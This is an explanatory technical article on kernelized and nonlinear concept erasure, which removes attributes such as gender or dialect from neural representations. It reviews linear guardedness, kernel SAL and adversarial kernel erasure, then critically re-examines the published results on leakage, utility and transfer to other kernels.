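# Kernelized and Nonlinear Concept Erasure

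## What is nonlinear concept erasure, and why is linear erasure not enough?

Concept erasure is a family of techniques for removing one attribute from the vectors that a neural network computes, while changing the rest of their content as little as possible. A network turns each input, such as a word, a document or a chest X-ray, into a vector called its representation, typically a list of several hundred or a few thousand numbers. Other programs can then use these representations. For example, a classifier trained on the representations of professional biographies can learn to tell surgeons from journalists. The same vectors usually also contain information that the classifier's owner would rather exclude, such as whether the biography describes a man or a woman. Linear erasure hides the attribute from linear classifiers, which compare a weighted sum of the coordinates with a threshold.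 Nonlinear erasure aims to hide it from a much larger set of classifiers, including ordinary neural networks, that can also use products and other combinations of coordinates.

The concept, C, is the attribute to remove, which for the biographies is gender. An eraser is a function that takes a representation X and returns an erased representation Z. An adversary (also called an attacker or probe) is a classifier trained on erased representations with known labels to predict C for the others. It is trained after the eraser is finished, so it can adapt to whatever information remains. Leakage is how well the adversary predicts C, and utility is how well a classifier performs a wanted task, here predicting profession. A result means little without both numbers. *Kernelized Concept Erasure* (Ravfogel, Vargas and colleagues, 2022) notes in a footnote that setting every vector to zero trivially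 erases any concept.

### Why remove a concept

Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti (2026), in *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure*, trace the removal of sensitive attributes back to work on fair classification. De-Arteaga, Romanov and colleagues (2019), in *Bias in Bios*, studied classifiers that predict occupation from online biographies. They compared true positive rates (for example, the share of surgeons whom the classifier recognises as surgeons) for women and men. The differences correlated with the gender imbalance in each occupation, so such a classifier may compound the imbalance. Some bias remained after first names and pronouns were deleted from the text, and the classifiers used proxies for the missing words. That is a reason to edit the vector that represents the text as well as the text itself. However, Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham (2026), in *Principled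 Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering*, warn that erasure does not guarantee fairness, because the attribute can be entangled with content that the task needs, and too little erasure can create a false sense of protection.

Privacy is a second reason, and it involves a more hostile adversary. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) considers a data custodian who releases vectors computed from chest radiographs so that other sites can train detectors of pneumothorax (a collapsed lung). The vectors may also reveal whether a patient had a chest tube, and therefore a past invasive treatment. The attacker could be a participating hospital, which knows which of its own patients had chest tubes and can train a model on their vectors to infer the same about other hospitals' patients.

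Researchers also erase concepts to find out which ones a model uses. *LEACE* (2023), which introduced the linear eraser of that name, gives the argument for this method. If a model uses a concept, its outputs must carry information about the concept, and so must the hidden states from which it computes them. An experimenter can therefore erase the concept from the hidden states and check whether the model's behaviour changes. For this inference to hold, the erasure must prevent classifiers at least as expressive as the later layers from detecting the concept, because a deep network may still be able to use a concept that linear classifiers can't detect.

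### What linear erasure guarantees

A representation x linearly guards C when no linear predictor b + Wx achieves a lower expected loss on C than the best constant predictor, which ignores x. This must hold for every convex loss function, including the cross-entropy loss commonly used to train classifiers. *LEACE* proves that this is equivalent to every class having the same mean vector, which is much easier to check. For the biographies, the average vector of the women's texts must equal the average vector of the men's. One direction of the proof follows from Jensen's inequality. Because the loss is convex, a linear predictor's expected loss is at least as high as it would be if every point were replaced by its class mean. If the class means are equal, the predictor would then receive the same vector every time and output a constant, so it cannot do better than the best constant predictor.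 Another equivalent condition is that every coordinate of the representation has zero covariance with the class label.

The eraser itself reaches equal means with the smallest possible change, measured by mean squared distance. It rescales the data so that all directions have equal variance, projects away the directions that correlate with C, and undoes the rescaling:

r(x) = x − W⁺PW(x − μ)

Here μ is the overall mean, W the rescaling matrix, W⁺ its pseudoinverse, and P the projection onto the directions in which the rescaled data covary with C. For a two-valued concept, the eraser removes at most one direction out of hundreds. He and colleagues add that users estimate the means and covariances from a sample, so the guarantee holds exactly on that sample but not necessarily on new data.

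### A concept with no linear trace

Two classes can have equal means and still be perfectly separable by a nonlinear classifier. Suppose a representation has two independent coordinates, x₁ and x₂, each +1 or −1 with equal probability, and let the concept be their product, C = x₁x₂. The class C = +1 contains the points (1, 1) and (−1, −1), and the class C = −1 contains (1, −1) and (−1, 1), so both classes have mean (0, 0). The covariance of x₁ with C is also zero, since E[x₁C] = E[x₁²x₂] = E[x₂] = 0, and the same holds for x₂. The representation therefore already linearly guards C, so P in the formula above is zero and the eraser returns its input unchanged. But multiplying the two coordinates still recovers C exactly, even though neither coordinate alone carries any information about it.

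Linear guardedness concerns convex losses, and accuracy is not one, so a linear rule can still beat a constant guess on accuracy. The rule "C = +1 if x₁ + x₂ > 1" is linear and is right on three of the four points, which is 75% against 50% for a constant guess. Logistic regression will not find this rule, because its optimum on these data is the constant prediction. He and colleagues make a similar remark about AUROC, a measure of how well a score ranks positive cases above negative ones. Equal means do not guarantee that every linear score ranks at chance level, although a linear probe that minimises a strictly convex loss, such as the logistic loss, does end up with a constant score on the data used to fit the eraser.

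Real representations are messier, but something similar happens in them. Ravfogel and colleagues started with word vectors from which even a linear classifier could predict gender with over 99% accuracy. After they erased gender with the linear version of their method, a linear classifier's accuracy was 54%, but a neural network with a single hidden layer still reached 97%. The vectors evidently encoded gender redundantly. Erasure removed the linear signal, but enough information remained in other forms for a small network to predict gender.

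*LEACE* suggests that fundamentally nonlinear methods may be unnecessary, citing interpretability research that describes networks as encoding features in linear subspaces. It instead applies the linear eraser at each layer in turn. That may well be enough for studying how one particular network uses a concept, but it does not help against someone who holds the erased vectors and can train any classifier on them, as in the hospital radiograph example.

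### Kernels

In the two-bit example a linear classifier would succeed if only it had the product x₁x₂ as an extra coordinate. Kernel methods generalise this remedy. They map each vector x to a longer vector of features, Φ(x), and then do linear work on the features. The function Φ is the feature map. For a two-dimensional vector, the features up to degree 2 are

Φ(x) = (1, √2·x₁, √2·x₂, x₁², x₂², √2·x₁x₂)

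There are six features: a constant, the two coordinates, their squares and their product. In the coin-flip example, the product feature has mean +√2 in one class and −√2 in the other. A linear classifier on these six features predicts C perfectly, and a linear eraser now has a difference in class means to remove.

The factors of √2 are there to make the inner product come out neatly. Multiply Φ(x) and Φ(y) entry by entry, add up the results, and the sum is

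1 + 2x₁y₁ + 2x₂y₂ + x₁²y₁² + x₂²y₂² + 2x₁x₂y₁y₂ = (1 + x₁y₁ + x₂y₂)²

Computing the right-hand side takes only the ordinary inner product of x and y, one addition and one squaring. A function that equals an inner product of features in this way is a kernel, κ(x, y) = Φ(x)ᵀΦ(y), and it can measure the similarity between x and y. The general polynomial kernel is (γxᵀy + α)ᵈ, with a degree d and two positive settings γ and α. A vector of 768 numbers, the size that the language model BERT produces, has 296,065 features up to degree 2, but computing the kernel takes little more work than one inner product of length 768.

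The Gaussian kernel, also known as the RBF kernel, is κ(x, y) = exp(−γ‖x − y‖²). It equals 1 when the two vectors are equal and falls towards 0 as they move apart, faster for larger γ. Expanding the exponential produces products of coordinates of every degree, so the feature vector has infinitely many entries and can't be written out in full. For N data points, the kernel values form an N × N table called the Gram matrix, whose entry in row n and column m is κ(xₙ, xₘ). Any method that uses the data only through inner products can use this table instead of the feature vectors. For the four coin-flip points and the degree-2 kernel above, the Gram matrix has 9 everywhere on the diagonal and 1 everywhere else.

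The functions that a kernel can express form its reproducing kernel Hilbert space, or RKHS. A Hilbert space may have infinitely many dimensions, but lengths, angles and projections work as they do in ordinary geometry, so a linear eraser can operate there. Each function in the RKHS is linear in the features, f(x) = ⟨θ, Φ(x)⟩. Fitting a finite dataset requires only weighted sums of kernel values, f(x) = Σₘ βₘκ(xₘ, x). In the coin-flip example, giving weight +1 to the two points with C = +1 and weight −1 to the two with C = −1 produces the sum 8x₁x₂, which classifies all four points correctly.

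A kernel makes a nonlinear problem linear, but only in its own feature space. Another kernel, or the same one with a different γ, has a different feature map, and Ravfogel and colleagues found that gender erased under one kernel could still be recovered under others.

### Three strengths of claim

The people who propose an eraser can claim three quite different things for it, and much confusion comes from taking one for another.

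Erasure methods can claim protection against one named class of classifiers. *Log-linear Guardedness and its Implications* (2022) defines a representation as guarded with respect to a family of classifiers if no classifier in that family can predict the concept from it. Linear guardedness is the special case where the family consists of linear predictors. Erasure in a kernel's feature space aims to protect against classifiers that are linear in those features, but Akbari and colleagues stress that an attacker can get around it by exploiting nonlinear patterns in the same feature space. Such claims can be proven, as the one for equal means is, but they don't cover attackers who use classifiers outside the family.

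Testing an eraser against particular attackers gives weaker evidence, though it often covers stronger attackers. Researchers train several classifiers on the erased vectors and report the best accuracy any of them reaches, so the result depends on which classifiers they include. Akbari and colleagues take the maximum over ten: three training runs of a neural network and seven settings of a support vector machine with a Gaussian kernel. In one experiment with a simplified eraser, their neural networks performed at chance while one of the support vector machines reached around 80% accuracy. If they had used only the networks, they would have had good reason to think the concept was gone. They attribute the networks' failure to difficulty in training, because the same kind of network caught up once they had reduced the dimension of the data.

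Independence between Z and C protects against every attacker who sees only Z. Z and C are independent when Z has the same distribution for every value of C, or equivalently when their mutual information I(Z;C) is zero. Anything an attacker computes from Z alone is then also independent of C, regardless of the attacker's data or computing power. Simai and colleagues base their definition of perfect nonlinear guardedness on this condition. They also require Z to retain as much information about X as any representation computed from X and independent of C can, which rules out the vector of zeros whenever a better one exists. Independence is hard to verify because it is a property of the whole population. One can make class means equal on a sample and check this by averaging, but no finite sample of high-dimensional vectors verifies independence in that way. An eraser can still train towards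 independence using HSIC, a kernel measure of dependence, or MMD, a kernel measure of distance between distributions.

### The benchmarks

Three sources of data recur throughout the literature on nonlinear erasure, one of them in two versions.

| Benchmark | Concept to erase | Task to preserve | Majority-class rate of the concept |
|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe word vectors | gender association of the word | none; word similarity as a check | about 50% |
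| Bias in Bios | gender | profession (28 classes) | 53.7% |
| DIAL-Sentiment | dialect, as a proxy for race | happy or sad | 63.07% |
| DIAL-Mention | dialect, as a proxy for race | whether the tweet mentions another user | 50% |

GloVe gives each word one fixed vector, regardless of context. In the erasure dataset, each vector has a binary label, male-biased or female-biased. The dataset has no classification task, so to check whether erasure had damaged other information, Ravfogel and colleagues tested whether similarities between the erased vectors still agreed with human ratings of word pairs.

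De-Arteaga and colleagues introduced Bias in Bios, a collection of biographies. *Debiasing Embeddings for Reduced Gender Bias in Text Classification* (2019) reports that it contains 397,340 texts, between 18 and 194 tokens long, from sixteen crawls of the web between 2014 and 2018. *Downstream bias mitigation is all you need* (2024) explains that gender is inferred from the pronouns in each biography rather than reported by the subjects. Erasure studies usually pass the texts through BERT or a larger language model and keep one vector per biography. Before erasure, Akbari and colleagues could predict gender from the BERT vectors with 99.4% accuracy. The professions are unbalanced. Professors make up about 30% of the sample, so a classifier that always predicts "professor" is about 30% accurate.

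The DIAL tweets come from a corpus by Blodgett, Green and O'Connor (2016), in *Demographic Dialectal Variation in Social Media*. They used the demographics associated with geo-located messages to train a model that identifies language resembling African-American English. Erasure papers commonly call the resulting label "race", but it is an inferred label for dialect. *Racial Disparity in Natural Language Processing* (2017) points out that not all African-Americans speak African-American English and not all of its speakers are African-American. An eraser that succeeds on DIAL has removed the traces of a dialect, but other hints of the writer's race may remain.

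The last column of the table gives the accuracy an attacker gets by ignoring the vectors and always guessing the most common class. On Bias in Bios, always guessing "male" is right 53.7% of the time. If Z and C are independent, no attacker can do better, because one who answers c with probability q(c) is right with probability Σ q(c)·P(C = c), a weighted average of the class shares that cannot exceed the largest share. Leakage is accuracy above this baseline, so an accuracy of 60% is ten points of leakage on DIAL-Mention, but it is below the baseline on DIAL-Sentiment and doesn't show leakage there.

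When the classes are unequal, holding even the best possible attacker to the floor does not establish independence either. Suppose the erased tweets of DIAL-Sentiment fell into two equally large groups, with 27% African-American English in one and about 47% in the other. A tweet's group would carry information about its dialect, but the best guess in both groups would be Standard American English, so accuracy could never exceed 63.07%. On DIAL-Mention, where the labels are balanced, any dependence would let the best possible attacker beat 50%, but the attackers researchers train may perform much worse than the best possible one.

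## How is a concept erased in a kernel feature space?

In the coin-flip example, an eraser that works on the six degree-2 features only has to set one of them, √2·x₁x₂, to zero. In real representations, the concept lies along an unknown direction among hundreds of thousands of features, or infinitely many, and an eraser has to find that direction without writing the features out. The result then has to be converted back into a vector of the original kind, because programs that use the representations take such vectors as input. Ravfogel and colleagues used adversarial training to find the direction and, less successfully, trained a neural network to convert the result back. The same work appeared at the EMNLP conference under the title *Adversarial Concept Erasure in Kernel Space* (2022).

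### A projection against a predictor

The method extends a linear one from *Linear Adversarial Concept Erasure* (Ravfogel, Twiton and colleagues, 2022), which trains a predictor and a projection against each other. The predictor has weights θ. The projection P deletes k directions from every representation before the predictor receives it. The objective is

min over θ, max over P: Σₙ ℓ(yₙ, θᵀPxₙ)

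where yₙ is the concept label of example n and ℓ is a loss such as the logistic loss. Gradient steps on θ lower the loss, and gradient steps on P raise it. The kernel version deletes a single direction w, so P = I − wwᵀ for a w of length 1.

For squared loss, the best direction to delete is Xᵀy, the covariance between the representation and the label. An older method, INLP, from *Null It Out* (2020), instead trains a linear classifier, deletes the direction of its weights, and repeats. For regression, it would first delete (XᵀX)⁻¹Xᵀy, which is generally a different direction, so it may delete more directions than necessary.

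With logistic loss, *Linear Adversarial Concept Erasure* gives no formula for the projection P. The set of projections is not convex, because the average of two projections that delete different directions is not a projection. The method therefore searches a larger set, the Fantope, which contains all projections of the required rank and all their weighted averages. These are the symmetric matrices whose eigenvalues lie between 0 and 1 and have a fixed sum. After each gradient step on P, the algorithm moves P to the nearest matrix in the Fantope. The paper describes the relaxed game as convex–concave, a kind of game in which alternating steps on θ and P behave well. This description seems too generous, because a convex loss of θᵀPx is convex in P as well as in θ, so steps on P that raise the loss can get stuck at a local optimum.

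For a two-valued concept this hardly matters, because the equal-means theorem in *LEACE*, published a year later, gives the answer directly for predictors with an intercept. Deleting one direction makes the two class means equal only if that direction is the difference between them, so subtracting one mean from the other gives the vector that the adversarial search finds more slowly.

### The same game with kernels

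To move the game into a feature space, Ravfogel and colleagues replace xₙ with Φ(xₙ). The weights θ and the direction w now have as many entries as there are features, possibly infinitely many. A representer lemma makes them manageable: both can be weighted sums of the training points' feature vectors,

w = Σₙ αₙΦ(xₙ) and θ = Σₙ βₙΦ(xₙ)

The lemma holds because components outside the span of the training features help neither prediction nor erasure. Once w lies in that span, any part of θ perpendicular to the span adds zero to every training prediction. If w had a part outside the span, deleting w would still leave every training point distinguishable, and a predictor could compensate for the deletion. The lemma is weaker than the usual theorems of this kind because it covers only local optima.

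The prediction for a point z after erasure is then

⟨θ, PΦ(z)⟩ = ⟨θ, Φ(z)⟩ − ⟨θ, w⟩⟨w, Φ(z)⟩ / ⟨w, w⟩

Every inner product here is a weighted sum of kernel values. For example, ⟨w, w⟩ = αᵀKα, where K is the Gram matrix. In the coin-flip example, the difference between the class means corresponds to α = 1 for the two points with C = +1 and α = −1 for the other two. Deleting that direction lowers a point's similarity to itself from 9 to 7 and its similarity to the other point in its class from 1 to −1. It also raises the point's similarity to each point in the other class from 1 to 3. The point's average similarity to its own class, (7 − 1)/2 = 3, then equals its average similarity to the other class, (3 + 3)/2 = 3.

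The products in the formula above need only Kα and Kβ, which take about N² operations to compute for N training points. Ravfogel and colleagues give a looser bound of O(N⁴) for the objective, because their version of the formula contains a separate N × N matrix for each of the N² pairs of points. For the 7,350 words they train on, that bound is about 3 × 10¹⁵ operations per evaluation, and they conclude that using more than a few hundred examples would be infeasible. A faster formula would still leave a search over α with no convex relaxation. The Nyström approximation addresses both problems.

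### The Nyström approximation

The Nyström method gives each point a short, explicit feature vector whose inner products approximate the kernel. It builds on the eigendecomposition of the Gram matrix, K = UΣUᵀ. If the features of point n are row n of U√Σ, their inner products reproduce K exactly, but computing them takes N³ operations and produces N features per point. If K has rank L, or is treated as if it did, L features are enough and the computation takes about L³ + L²N operations. Ravfogel and colleagues set L = 1,024, which requires roughly nine billion operations for their data, done once. The features of a new point are a sum of the training points' features, weighted by its kernel similarity to each.

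With these features, Φ̃(x), the kernel game is the linear game with different inputs, so the Fantope method applies unchanged. Ravfogel and colleagues ran it for 35,000 batches of 256 words and kept the projection that most reduced a linear classifier's accuracy on held-out words. A new linear classifier trained on the projected features reached 50.59% accuracy, compared with 50.58% for always guessing the larger class, so the erasure works in the approximate feature space. The exact kernel can still have features that the 1,024 approximate ones don't capture.

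### Back to the original space

The projection leaves each word with 1,024 numbers, but a user of GloVe wants a vector in the original 300 coordinates. A pre-image of a point in the RKHS is a vector in the original space whose features are exactly that point, and *Kernel Mean Embedding of Distributions* (2016), a review, notes that one typically does not exist. In the coin-flip example, erasure turns the features of (1, 1) into (1, √2, √2, 1, 1, 0). This point has no pre-image, because the second and third entries require x₁ = x₂ = 1, which would make the last entry √2 instead of 0.

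So one has to approximate. *Curveball Steering* (2026) averages training vectors, giving more weight to those whose features lie near the target, or fits a regularised regression. *Solving the pre-image problem in kernel PCA* (2026) derives a solution for kernel PCA, a related method that finds the main directions of variation in a feature space. Under one of its two alternative assumptions, each coordinate of x is a function in the RKHS, so the coordinates can be computed from a feature vector with inner products. This can undo the erasure. In the coin-flip example, the inner products would give the original x₁ and x₂, because the projection deleted only their product.

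Ravfogel and colleagues train a neural network f that takes the original vector x and outputs a vector of the same length. Its loss for each word is

‖PΦ̃(x) − Φ̃(f(x))‖² + ‖(I − P)Φ̃(f(x))‖²

The first loss term is small when the features of the output match the erased features. The second penalises any component of the output's features that remains along the deleted direction. The network has two hidden layers, of 512 and 300 units, and adds its result to its input, so it only has to learn the change to the input. Once trained, it needs no kernel computations.

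Neither term forces the deleted component to zero. On the coin-flip data, with the exact degree-2 features, a network that minimises this loss perfectly leaves the concept fully recoverable. It maps (1, 1) to about (0.69, 0.69) and shrinks the other three points towards the origin in the same way. The product of the coordinates falls from 1 to 0.48 in size but keeps its sign, so it still gives C for every point. GloVe vectors give the network more coordinates to adjust, 300 in all, and the average relative reconstruction error there was 1.81% (range 0.45% to 7.94%). Even an error this small could contain much of the concept, which occupies only one direction among 1,024.

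### What an adversary with the same kernel recovers

The important test is therefore on the network's outputs. The GloVe data contain 15,000 words, of which 4,500 form the test set. The 7,500 words furthest along the "he" minus "she" direction are labeled male-biased, and the 7,500 at the other end are labeled female-biased. Because these labels are computed from the vectors themselves, the accuracy above 99% that every kernel reached before erasure is close to guaranteed, at least for the linear kernel. After erasure, Ravfogel and colleagues trained support vector machines (SVMs) with the eraser's kernel and settings, but used the exact kernel instead of the Nyström approximation. Besides the polynomial and Gaussian kernels, they tried the Laplace kernel, exp(−γ‖x − y‖₁), the sigmoid kernel, tanh(γxᵀy + α), and two mixtures of kernels.

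| Kernel of eraser and adversary | Mean gender accuracy after erasure | Range over settings |
|---|---|---|
| Polynomial | 0.59 | 0.49–0.93 |
| Gaussian (RBF) | 0.69 | 0.49–0.89 |
| Laplace | 0.75 | 0.62–0.88 |
| Sigmoid | 0.49 | 0.49 |
| Linear | 0.54 | one setting |
| Learned mixture | 0.69 | one setting |
| Uniform mixture | 0.49 | one setting |

The paper sums this up as effective protection for most kernels, but the means combine near-perfect results with near-total failures. With the Gaussian kernel, accuracy was 0.49 at γ = 0.1, 0.68 at γ = 0.15 and 0.89 at γ = 0.2. Perhaps erasure gets harder as the kernel becomes more nonlinear. But it is also possible that the adversaries with low scores were simply weak. Ravfogel and colleagues scale the GloVe vectors to length 1 before erasure, and for such vectors the polynomial and Gaussian kernels are both power series in xᵀy. The accuracies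 follow the coefficient of (xᵀy)² rather closely, whichever family the kernel belongs to:

| Kernel and settings | Coefficient of (xᵀy)² | Gender accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian, γ = 0.1 | 0.016 | 0.49 |
| Polynomial, d = 2, γ = 0.15, α = 1 | 0.023 | 0.54 |
| Polynomial, d = 3, γ = 0.1, α = 1 | 0.030 | 0.65 |
| Gaussian, γ = 0.15 | 0.033 | 0.68 |
| Gaussian, γ = 0.2 | 0.054 | 0.89 |
| Polynomial, d = 3, γ = 0.15, α = 1 | 0.068 | 0.92 |

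An SVM penalises large weights, and when the coefficient is small, it needs large weights to use quadratic information. The low scores may therefore be due more to this penalty than to the eraser. The coefficients are only approximate after erasure, because the vectors may no longer have length 1. However, a Gaussian adversary with γ = 0.3 reached 96% on the vectors produced by the eraser with γ = 0.1, which supports the same explanation.

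The sigmoid result is even less informative. Ravfogel and colleagues used γ of at most 0.005 and α of at most 0.01, and tanh is nearly linear for inputs that small. Their sigmoid kernel is in effect a linear kernel with very small values. That would also explain why it did worse as an adversary than the linear kernel, which surprised them.

They also ran WEAT, a word association test that measures, for example, how much closer male first names lie to scientific terms than to artistic ones, relative to female names. The statistic fell from 1.56 to about 0.74 for every kernel, so by this measure the nonlinear erasers did no better than the linear one.

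### What the erasure costs

Erasing the concept only slightly damaged other information. On SimLex-999, a set of word pairs with human similarity ratings, the correlation between the ratings and the similarities of the vectors fell from 0.400 to between 0.387 and 0.396, depending on the kernel. In a more practical test, Ravfogel and colleagues used the Gaussian kernel to erase gender from BERT vectors of the biographies, then trained a linear classifier to predict profession. Its accuracy was 74.19%, compared with 76.93% on the original vectors.

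They read this as a sign that profession is largely independent of the gender information they removed. But the leakage results above show that, on GloVe at least, much of the gender information stayed in the vectors. The small losses came from an incomplete erasure, and a thorough one might cause larger losses.

### Kernel SAL

*Gold Doesn't Always Glitter* (Shao, Ziser and Cohen, 2022) removes the concept without an adversary. Its linear method, SAL (spectral attribute removal), computes the cross-covariance matrix Ω between the representation and the concept labels and takes its singular value decomposition, Ω = UΣVᵀ. The first column of U is the direction in which the representation covaries most with the concept, and each later column is the next strongest direction at right angles to those before it. SAL deletes the first k directions and keeps the rest, whereas methods that use this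 decomposition normally keep the strongest. For a two-valued concept and centred data, there is only one direction to delete, the covariance Xᵀy, which is also the solution of the adversarial game with squared loss.

SAL is much faster than INLP, taking 0.03 seconds against 50 seconds on the GloVe words and 0.37 seconds against 100 minutes on a set of tweets. After SAL deleted two directions from the GloVe vectors, a linear classifier's accuracy on gender fell from 100% to 50.2%. But SVMs with polynomial and Gaussian kernels could still predict gender after SAL had deleted 30 directions, which partly motivated a kernel version.

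Kernel SAL needs the same directions in feature space, where Ω may be infinitely large. It obtains them from two N × N Gram matrices, K for the representations and M for the labels. Let F be the matrix whose columns are the feature vectors of the training points, so that FᵀF = K. Up to a constant, ΩΩᵀ = FMFᵀ, and the directions to delete are its leading eigenvectors. If v is an eigenvector of MK with eigenvalue λ, then

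ΩΩᵀFv = FMKv = λFv

so Fv, a weighted sum of training features, is one of those directions. Akbari and colleagues describe the strongest direction in more general terms, as the function f of the representation that, together with some function g of the label, has the largest covariance among functions of norm 1.

In the coin-flip example, let each entry of M be 1 if its two points share a class and 0 otherwise, as with a linear kernel on one-hot labels. The largest eigenvalue of MK is 24, and its eigenvector weights all four points equally. The second is 16, and its eigenvector gives +1 to one class and −1 to the other. The first direction is the average of the data, and the second encodes the concept. Centring the features would remove the first direction and leave only the second.

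The GloVe results are similar. Before erasure, Shao and colleagues could predict gender with 100%, 99.9% and 95.7% accuracy using linear, degree-2 polynomial and Gaussian kernels. Deleting one direction did not change the linear and polynomial results, and lowered the Gaussian result to 86.3%. Deleting two directions lowered the three accuracies to 50.2%, 44.5% and 50.2%. The theory assumes centred data, for which deleting one direction should be enough to erase a two-valued concept, so the mean was probably not subtracted. On a balanced test set of 4,500 words, 44.5% is much too far below 50% to be chance, and an attacker who reversed every prediction would be right 55.5% of the time.

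On the classification tasks Shao and colleagues measured fairness and not leakage, using the gap in true positive rates between groups. The kernel computations limited them to 15,000 training examples, which took about five hours on one processor. With two directions deleted, the results for the biographies were:

| Method | Profession accuracy, before → after | Gap between women and men, before → after |
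|---|---|---|
| Linear SAL (full dataset) | 0.80 → 0.78 | 0.21 → 0.09 |
| Kernel SAL, polynomial | 0.77 → 0.77 | 0.33 → 0.25 |
| Kernel SAL, Gaussian | 0.61 → 0.68 | 0.23 → 0.31 |

With the Gaussian kernel, erasure made the classifier more accurate but less fair. Shao and colleagues suspect that the classifier had been overfitting because the feature space was too rich, and that deleting directions reduced this. On tweets, with dialect as the concept, sentiment accuracy did not change, and the gap fell from 0.14 to 0.13 with the polynomial kernel and from 0.15 to 0.12 with the Gaussian. Linear SAL reduced it from 0.14 to 0.11. The linear runs used more data, so the comparison is not exact, but there is no sign in these figures that kernel erasure made the classifiers fairer than linear erasure did.

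### What each method returns, and what holds for it

Ravfogel and colleagues return a vector in the original space. It can be used anywhere the original was, including in the network that produced it, and anyone can attack it with any classifier. Kernel SAL instead returns either N − k features for each example (14,998 when there are 15,000 training examples and k is 2) or a reduced Gram matrix. Any later classifier has to work with these because the method never computes a pre-image. To process a new example, the user must compute its kernel similarity to every training example. This requires keeping the original, unerased training vectors, which is awkward if the purpose of erasure was privacy.

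In exchange, kernel SAL has a guarantee. If k covers every direction that covaries with the labels, the class means in feature space are equal on the data used to fit it, so the features linearly guard the concept on those data. The same holds for the adversarial method within its 1,024 approximate features if it finds the right direction, but the pre-image network does not preserve the property. The only evidence of erasure in the vectors that users receive is how accurately the adversaries trained so far can predict the concept.

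Kernel SAL's guarantee also covers only classifiers that are linear in its features. In the coin-flip example, erasure sets the product feature to zero but leaves √2·x₁ and √2·x₂ unchanged, so an attacker can recover C for every point by multiplying those two. Shao and colleagues list this dependence on one type of nonlinearity as a limitation of their method.

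## Does protection against one kernel carry over to other adversaries?

Protection against one kernel is of little use if an attacker can switch to another. Ravfogel and colleagues hoped that the right kernel would solve this problem. Their "exhaustive RKHS hypothesis" is that, for some kernel, erasing gender in its feature space and converting the result back yields GloVe vectors from which no nonlinear classifier can recover gender. That single feature space would then hold everything the original vectors encode about gender. They tried 31 erasers, counting each setting of each kernel separately, and a small neural network could still recover gender after every one.

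### The transfer test

Ravfogel and colleagues trained new adversaries on the erased vectors from the same-kernel experiment, with one fixed setting for each kernel. The polynomial adversary had degree 3, γ = 0.5 and α = 0.3. The Gaussian and Laplace adversaries had γ = 0.3, and the sigmoid adversary had γ = 0.01 and α = 0. No eraser had used any of these settings. The researchers also trained a neural network adversary with one hidden layer of 128 units. The last column gives the range over the six nonlinear eraser types, after averaging over each type's settings.

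| Adversary | Gender accuracy after linear erasure | Gender accuracy after nonlinear erasure |
|---|---|---|
| Polynomial | 98% | 98% |
| Learned mixture of kernels | 98% | 97–98% |
| Neural network | 97% | 97% |
| Gaussian | 96% | 93–96% |
| Laplace | 93% | 89–94% |
| Linear | 54% | 55–65% |
| Uniform mixture of kernels | 49% | 49–64% |
| Sigmoid | 49% | 49% |

The neural network recovered gender with 97% accuracy whichever kernel the eraser used. Against polynomial erasers, polynomial adversaries with the same settings as the eraser had averaged 59%, but the new polynomial adversary reached 98%. Erasers that combined several kernels protected no better than those with one.

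Only the linear, sigmoid and uniform-mixture adversaries did badly, and we can learn little about nonlinear erasure from their low scores. The sigmoid kernel is almost linear at these settings, so it and the linear kernel mostly test whether linear information is gone. The uniform mixture contains nonlinear kernels, but it must be a weak adversary, because it scored 49% even after linear erasure, when the polynomial adversary could still predict gender almost perfectly. Its 49% in the same-kernel test is therefore no evidence that the eraser worked, though it looked like a complete success.

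### Linear erasure did about as well

The two columns of the table hardly differ. Among the nonlinear erasers, only the sigmoid ones lowered the Gaussian and Laplace adversaries' scores by more than a point compared with linear erasure, to 93% and 89%. They also left the most linear information, with the linear adversary reaching 65%. Ravfogel and colleagues write that nonlinear erasure prevents adversaries from recovering gender more effectively than linear erasure does, but the transfer results don't show this.

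A Gaussian adversary with γ = 0.1 scored 49% after erasure with the same kernel. The nonlinear part of the erasure might have contributed to this result, but Ravfogel and colleagues did not report the adversary's score after linear erasure. If that score were also 49%, the nonlinear part would have contributed nothing.

This also casts doubt on the contrast between 59% and 98%. The new polynomial adversary differs from the erasers' kernels, but it is also much stronger than the adversaries in the same-kernel test. Accuracy in that test rose with the kernel's coefficient of (xᵀy)², and the new adversaries continue the trend: the Gaussian one, with a coefficient of 0.099, reached 96%, and the polynomial one, with 0.225, reached 98%. The apparent failure to transfer may therefore be largely due to the new adversaries being stronger.

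The same coefficients may explain why so little nonlinear erasure reached the original space. In every polynomial and Gaussian kernel that Ravfogel and colleagues used for erasure, the coefficient of xᵀy is at least five times that of (xᵀy)². The network that converts the features back into vectors minimises a squared error that weights each feature in proportion to these coefficients, so leaving quadratic information about gender in the vectors adds little to the error. In the polynomial adversary's kernel, the quadratic coefficient (0.225) is larger than the linear one (0.135). The erasers probably removed mostly linear information, and this adversary relied more on the quadratic information that remained.

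The word association test, WEAT, gives a similar picture in all three versions that Ravfogel and colleagues ran:

| Word groups compared | Effect size before erasure | After linear erasure | After nonlinear erasure, all settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific and artistic fields | 1.56 | 0.74 | 0.67–0.78 |
| Career and family | 1.69 | 0.72 | 0.70–0.77 |
| Mathematics and art | 1.56 | 0.79 | 0.76–0.82 |

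Linear erasure did as well here, which is unsurprising because WEAT compares words by the angle between their vectors and is not designed to detect gender information in products of coordinates. About half of the association remains in each test. The p-values rose from 0.000 to between 0.06 and 0.11, so the remaining association is not significant at the usual 5% level, but that does not show that it is gone.

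### Do different features explain the failure?

Ravfogel and colleagues say protection does not transfer because each kernel, and each setting of it, has its own feature map. For example, they write that even the features of a linear kernel are not a subset of those of a degree-2 polynomial kernel, though a footnote adds that they can be if every input has a fixed coordinate.

The example does not fit their own polynomial kernels, which have a constant α that does the work of a fixed coordinate:

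(γxᵀy + α)² = γ²(xᵀy)² + 2αγxᵀy + α²

The middle term is a linear kernel multiplied by 2αγ, so the linear features are present whenever α is positive. Every polynomial eraser in the experiment had an α of at least 0.8. Consistent with this, the linear adversary reached only 55% after polynomial erasure.

The explanation also cannot account for failures between polynomial kernels of the same degree. When α is positive, the features of a degree-3 kernel are a constant and all products of up to three coordinates. Changing γ or α changes only the weight of each product. If every product has the same average for male-biased and female-biased words, the averages remain equal under any weighting. An eraser with degree 3, γ = 0.15 and α = 1 that equalised these averages in the vectors it returned would therefore also stop an SVM with degree 3, γ = 0.5 and α = 0.3, but in the experiment that SVM reached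 98% after erasure with those settings.

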